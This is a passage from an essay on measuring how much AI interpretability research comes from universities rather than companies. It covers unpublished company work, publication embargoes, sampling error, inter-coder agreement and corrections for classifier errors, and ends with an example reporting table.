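The correction made little difference for generative AI as a whole. Under fractional counting, Anthropic had 62 of the five companies' 1,527 papers. Without those 62, the six universities' share would have been 71% instead of 70%.

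The same gap could be serious in interpretability. If universities wrote 70 papers and companies wrote 30, including 20 by Anthropic, a database that omitted Anthropic's papers would show an academic share of 88% instead of 70%.

Collecting papers from company websites can also tilt a comparison toward companies. Strauss and colleagues counted all research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites as generative AI research, but counted a university paper only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model". But they collected nothing from Meta's website, which they say probably understates the companies' impact.

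### Work shared only in part

Companies often publish a document about research they share only in part. For example, anyone can read the findings of Anthropic's study of emotion concepts, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because they lack access to the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study should still count as a full paper, since the academic share measures who published research, not how easily others can check it.

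Companies sometimes control what other people publish. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically come with tight limits on access and require the company's approval before publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. Evaluators mostly test models' behaviour, so this is only indirect evidence about interpretability. But similar terms could keep university papers out of a count too, if academics needed a company's permission to publish studies of its models.

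Publication delays move some papers into a later year's count. If a company finished 20 papers at an even rate during 2025 and delayed each by six months, only ten of them would appear that year. The academic share for 2025 would look too high, and the data would not show the reason.

### Are companies publishing less?

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Former staff said that the company was reluctant to release work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look weak. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The company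 replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic interests.

Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024 that top AI companies were asking employees to keep results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that commercial pressure meant some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable.

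The publication data are less clear than the interviews. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications on generative AI fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. But they also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which company secrecy would not explain. The same pattern could appear if the database had not yet processed all of the 2024 papers. The steeper fall at Google DeepMind does fit the newspaper's account, though Strauss and colleagues think the company's move from pure research towards products probably contributed.

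Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a July 2026 study in which Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis examined 317 AI companies worth more than $1 billion and found that 166 had never led a paper. In 2025, the companies led only 950 of about 919,000 AI papers worldwide. These figures show that the companies publish little, but they don't show a decline, and many of the companies may do little research. The study covers startups, so Google DeepMind is presumably not in it.

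None of this evidence is about interpretability, which Delaney and colleagues consider relatively safe to publish. They also expect impressive interpretability work to help a company recruit technical staff, which would give the company a reason to publish it.

Their analysis also suggests a commercial motive for secrecy, since a company that understands its models better may find it easier to build more useful ones. Google would also find it awkward to release a study that found signs of deception inside Gemini, even if the method was harmless.

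On balance, the public record does not suggest that companies have sharply cut back on publishing interpretability research so far. Anthropic's site had six new items by early July 2026, the same number as by early July 2025. Google DeepMind's team published unflattering results about its own research programme in the year of the reported clampdown. But companies could publish at a steady rate while leaving more work unpublished, especially if their teams have grown.

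### How much unseen work would change the answer

Nobody outside the companies can count what they never release, but it is possible to work out how much there would have to be to overturn a result. If *A* is the number of academic papers, *C* the number of visible company papers and *U* the number of unseen company papers, then:

academic share = *A* ÷ (*A* + *C* + *U*)

Universities lose their majority when *U* is greater than *A* − *C*. With 70 academic papers and 30 visible company papers, that means more than 40 unseen ones:

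| Unseen company papers | Part of company work that is unseen | Academic share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 10 | 25% | 64% |
| 20 | 40% | 58% |
| 30 | 50% | 54% |
| 40 | 57% | 50% |
| 60 | 67% | 44% |

Companies would therefore have to keep more than 57% of their work secret for universities to lose their majority. As a rough comparison, Conmy thought the survey missed half of Google DeepMind's papers. If a count missed half of every company's papers, universities would still account for 54% of the total. However, the papers he named were public, so his estimate doesn't measure how much work companies keep secret.

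The conclusion is much less secure if universities have a smaller lead. If conferences count 60 academic papers and 40 from companies, 20 uncounted company papers would erase that lead. Those 20 would be a third of the companies' actual total of 60.

Nonprofits and independent researchers reduce the margin further. Suppose universities have 60 papers, companies 25 and everyone else 15. Adding 20 uncounted company papers would reduce the universities' share to half, and adding 35 would bring companies level with universities. Anyone who writes that universities "dominate" should specify whether they mean a majority of all papers or only more papers than companies.

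The formula also favors companies by assuming that universities have no unseen work. Students abandon projects, and some theses never become papers. If universities had 20 unseen papers in the original example, companies would need more than 60 for universities to lose their majority. The fairest count applies the same standard to both and includes only work that was finished well enough to publish.

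The academic share also depends on what counts as a paper. If the 70 academic and 30 company papers were all from conferences, adding the 19 items from Anthropic's site in 2025 would lower that share to 59%. Excluding the seven monthly updates among those items would make it 62.5%. Both figures give a long study and a short note the same weight. Company papers also tend to be cited more than university papers, so the academic share of papers may not reflect academic influence.

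### Counting people instead of papers

Staff numbers are a useful second measure because a company can hide a paper more easily than it can hide a whole team. Introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin said mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Counting those researchers by employer would show roughly where the research capacity is, including people whose work is never made public.

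That breakdown is difficult to get because companies rarely say how many of their researchers work on interpretability, and people move between projects. Counting an organisation's entire staff under its best-known subject would overstate the size of some groups. A list of AI safety organisations would also miss professors who study models' internals but don't describe their work as safety.

Headcounts can also overstate the academic share when academics work on interpretability only part-time. Suppose 100 academics spend 40% of their time on it, while 60 company researchers work on it full-time. Universities then have 62.5% of the people but only 40% of the working time. Full-time equivalents are a better unit than headcount, although someone has to estimate how much time each person spends on interpretability.

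We can estimate *U* from staff numbers, but only by making the strong assumption that company researchers write papers at the same rate as academics. If the equivalent of 100 full-time academics wrote 70 papers and 60 company researchers wrote 30 visible ones, the companies would have written 42 at the academic rate. The missing 12 might be unseen work, but companies might equally write fewer and longer papers, or their researchers might spend time on tools and products.

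Headcount can be especially misleading at large companies. According to Herald Business, the July 2026 study found only eight researchers with five or more papers at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees. Most of the others may work in engineering, sales or support, or on research that OpenAI does not publish, and the headcount does not show how many are in each group.

AI agents now also weaken the link between staff numbers and research output. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside Anthropic at any given time. Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, which meant it could take a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviewed the work. These figures cover all of Anthropic's research, not only interpretability. Even so, a small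 company team with many agents could produce more than a larger university group, and ranking the two by headcount would then wrongly put the university group first.

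## Estimating the error and reporting the result

Software that sorts thousands of papers will miss some interpretability papers and put some institutions in the wrong sector. These mistakes do not necessarily cancel out, and counting more papers does not remove them. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to sort texts and found that researchers largely ignored such errors. To estimate the error, people have to label a random sample of papers themselves and compare their labels with the software's.

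### Checking a sample by hand

The sample has to be random, because checking only the doubtful cases misses confident mistakes. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* manually checked only the institutions on which three classifiers disagreed, so it would have missed any mistake that all three made.

The sample must also include papers that the topic classifier rejected, because any interpretability papers it missed are among them. Coders can read a smaller share of the rejected papers, such as 1 in 20 compared with half of the accepted ones, if they weight the results to account for the different sampling rates. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a correction method that stays valid however biased the software is, as long as the researchers know each paper's chance of selection and no paper's chance is zero or close to zero.

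The number of missed papers is still hard to estimate. Suppose coders read 500 of the 10,000 papers the classifier rejected and find 10 on interpretability. Their best estimate is that the classifier missed 200, but the true number could plausibly be from about 100 to 360.

Before they start, the coders need a written codebook with definitions and examples of borderline cases. It should settle whether a paper on steering a model through its activations counts as interpretability, and which sector Mila belongs to. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. In its example, a language model scored how specific students' study goals were. Agreement with experts on ten conversations was only 0.222, where 1 is perfect, partly because the model also rewarded goals for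 being measurable. After the researchers revised the instructions, agreement reached 0.894.

Papers used to improve the instructions cannot also be used to measure the final error, because the instructions will fit them unusually well. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the hand-labelled papers to develop the instructions, 40–60% to choose between versions, and 20–30% for the final test.

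Two coders should label the papers independently and measure their agreement before discussing any differences. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all papers belong in one category, as is likely with any-author labels. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 papers has a university author, and they agree on 92. If each coder says yes to 50 papers, kappa is 0.84. If each says yes to 94, kappa is only 0.29, because they would agree on about 89 papers by chance.

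James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, says that another statistic, Gwet's AC1, tends to be more stable in such cases, and here it would be 0.91. James also notes that not all researchers accept the usual thresholds for "good" agreement, and recommends reporting a confidence interval. It makes sense to publish the raw agreement too, and to decide in advance how much agreement is enough.

When the coders disagree, a third person can read the paper and decide. The original labels should stay on file with the reason for the decision. If several disputes have the same cause, the codebook probably needs another rule, and the coders should relabel every paper the new rule affects.

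### Sampling error

A random sample will differ somewhat from the full set by chance. If a proportion *p* of the *n* sampled papers are academic, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an academic share of 70% in a sample of 400 papers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 400), or about 4.5 percentage points.

The margin is smaller if the sample includes much of the full set. The AI Safety Research Tracker's interpretability category has 657 papers, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, so a sample of 400 would leave 257 unread. The lecture *Sampling from Finite Populations* gives √((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1)) as the factor by which to multiply the margin for a sample of *n* papers from a set of *N*. Here the factor is √(257 ÷ 656), or 0.63, which reduces the margin to 2.8 points.

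PEAS's *Finite Populations Corrections*, part of a guide to survey analysis, explains that this adjustment is appropriate only for statements about the fixed set. The margin of 2.8 points therefore applies to a report of who wrote those 657 papers, while a claim about how the field generally works, including in future years, should use 4.5. Even reading all 657 would leave a margin of 3.5 points for that broader claim.

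The formula assumes that each paper is either academic or not. Fractional scores vary less, so their margin is usually smaller. If half the papers score 1, 40% score 0.5 and the rest score 0, the share is again 70%, but the margin for 400 papers is 3.3 points instead of 4.5.

Breaking the sample down by year makes the margins of error much wider. With 100 sampled papers in each of two years, a fall in the academic share from 70% to 64% has a margin of about 13 points, so it could easily be chance.

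### Correcting for missed papers

Suppose a topic classifier finds 700 university papers and 300 company papers, and no paper has authors from both sectors. The hand-coded sample shows that it finds 90% of university papers but only 70% of company papers, perhaps because companies describe the work differently in their abstracts. Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the estimated true numbers:

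| | University | Company | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% | |
| Estimated true number | 778 | 429 | 64% |

The share changes only because the two rates differ. If the classifier found 80% of both kinds, the estimates would be 875 and 375, and the share would still be 70%. A single detection rate for all papers therefore cannot correct the academic share, however accurate that rate is.

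Using one error rate for groups whose error rates differ can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a test in which a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's accuracy differed greatly between the two models, and correcting both results with the same error rates made the better model appear worse, with high confidence. Error rates could likewise differ between university and company papers, so each group needs its own.

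The counts also need correcting for papers wrongly included. If 95% of the 700 university papers and 85% of the 300 company papers really are about interpretability, 665 and 255 remain. Dividing these by the same detection rates gives corrected counts of 739 and 364. The academic share is then 67%, a smaller drop than correcting only for missed papers would give.

### Correcting for mislabelled institutions

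Software can also find the right papers but put some of them in the wrong sector. For example, it might correctly label 98% of academic papers but also label 20% of the others academic, perhaps because it counts nonprofits as universities, and give an academic share of 70%.

Let *s* be the true share, *o* the observed share, *t* the proportion of academic papers labelled academic, and *f* the proportion of other papers labelled academic. The observed share combines correct and incorrect labels:

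*o* = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Collecting the terms with *s* gives:

*o* = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *s*

Solving for *s* gives the correction:

*s* = (*o* − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*) = (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ (0.98 − 0.20) = 0.64

In a set of 1,000 papers, about 641 would be academic and 359 would not. The software would label 628 of the academic papers and 72 of the others as academic, for a reported total of 700.

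Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Much of that uncertainty arises because the study used to measure the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

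Estimating the error rates from a small sample can make the corrected share of academic papers much less certain. Suppose the coders check 200 of the 1,000 papers and find that 128 are academic and 72 are not. If they knew the error rates exactly, the corrected share would have a margin of error of 3.6 points, treating the 1,000 papers as a sample of a wider field. Because they have to estimate the rates from those 200 papers, the margin is 5.9 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the small number of non-academic papers checked, and checking 144 of them instead of 72 would reduce the margin to 5.1 points.

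With the same error rates, the formula can also give an impossible result, such as a true share of 101% from an observed share of 99%. When this happens, the error rates may come from a different kind of paper, such as NLP papers with few nonprofit authors. The formula fails completely if *t* and *f* are equal, because the labels then contain no information about the sector.

If both problems occur, the sector labels need correcting first, because the detection rates apply to papers whose true sector is known. Dividing the corrected counts of 641 academic and 359 company papers by detection rates of 90% and 70% gives 712 and 513. Correcting these two moderate errors, which both inflate the academic share, therefore lowers it from 70% to 58%.

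For fractional shares, comparing averages is easier. Suppose the software gives an academic share of 70% for the whole set and 71% for the hand-coded sample, while the coders get 66% for that sample. The software's share for the sample is five points too high, so subtracting five points from 70% gives a corrected share of 65% for the whole set. Fang and colleagues list free software packages that use more refined versions of this method, called prediction-powered inference. In Fiedler's simulations, one such version worked better than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when the software's labels were poor.

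### Why definitions often matter more

A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not resolve disagreements about what to count. Bosten and Kleinberg's NLP count covers so many papers that its sampling error would be only about 0.4 percentage points, yet its academic share is 72% or 97%, depending on the definition.

In the set of four invented papers, changing only the counting rule moved the academic share from 25% to 100%. The share also depends on how authors with both university and company posts are classified, and sampling published papers cannot measure unpublished company work. A result such as "70%, plus or minus 4.5 points" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the margin covers all these sources of error. According to Gauffriau, many bibliometric studies do not justify their choice of counting method.

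If the fractional share is 70% and the university-only share is 55%, reading another thousand papers will not eliminate the difference, so readers need both figures as well as the margin of error.

### Comparing years

Measuring a trend requires the same method every year, because better software can change the observed academic share even when the true share stays the same. In the example with missed papers, suppose the true numbers stay at 778 university papers and 429 company papers, but an improved classifier finds 90% of each the next year. It will find 700 and 386, so the observed academic share will fall from 70% to 64%.

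Fang and colleagues warn that companies may update their online models without notice, and that small changes to a prompt can alter the labels. The safest approach is to process all years together with the same saved model, prompt and settings. This is easier with a downloadable model because researchers can keep the exact version.

The rules for assigning institutions to sectors should also stay the same from year to year, although the institution list still needs updating when new institutions appear or existing ones actually change type. Moving nonprofits into the academic group in 2026 would raise that year's share if earlier years kept the old labels.

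If the method has to change, the researchers should apply the new version to the earlier years too. If they no longer have the old papers or labels, they can at least count one year both ways and publish the difference. They should also check error rates for each year, since authors' vocabulary changes and a classifier that worked well in 2023 may miss papers on newer methods.

### A reporting table

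The table below shows how to report a count of the tracker's interpretability papers. The set of papers is real, but all the findings in the table are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Papers | 400, drawn at random from the 657 in the tracker's interpretability category |
| Topic definition | The tracker's published rubric, which puts XAI in a separate class |
| Venues | Main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
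| Years | 2019–2026, without NeurIPS 2026 |
| Affiliation source | First page of the final paper, then OpenReview history for missing entries |
| Sectors | University, government body, frontier developer, startup, other company, nonprofit, training programme, independent, unknown |
| Meaning of "academic" | Universities only |
| Main counting rule | Fractional, by author |
| Dual ties | Equal split between institutions. Authors with one university and one company hold 5% of the credit, so the share is 67.5% if they all count as company authors and 72.5% if they all count as university authors |
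| Unknowns | 8 papers (2%), kept in the denominator |
| Hand coding | Two coders read all 400 papers and agreed on 97% about whether there was a university author (κ = 0.88, 95% interval 0.82 to 0.95). A third person settled 12 disputes |
| Not estimated | Papers the tracker missed or wrongly included, and company work outside these venues |

The results need a separate table, with margins that apply only to this set of 657 papers:

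| Rule | Academic share | 95% margin, in points | Share if all unknown papers were academic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | 70% | At most 2.8 | 72% |
| Any-author | 85% | 2.2 | 87% |
| University-only | 55% | 3.1 | 57% |
| First-author | 73% | 2.7 | 75% |

A longer report could break these rows down by conference and year. It could also give the number of unique papers, as *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* does, to help readers spot duplicates. The labels for each paper should be public too.
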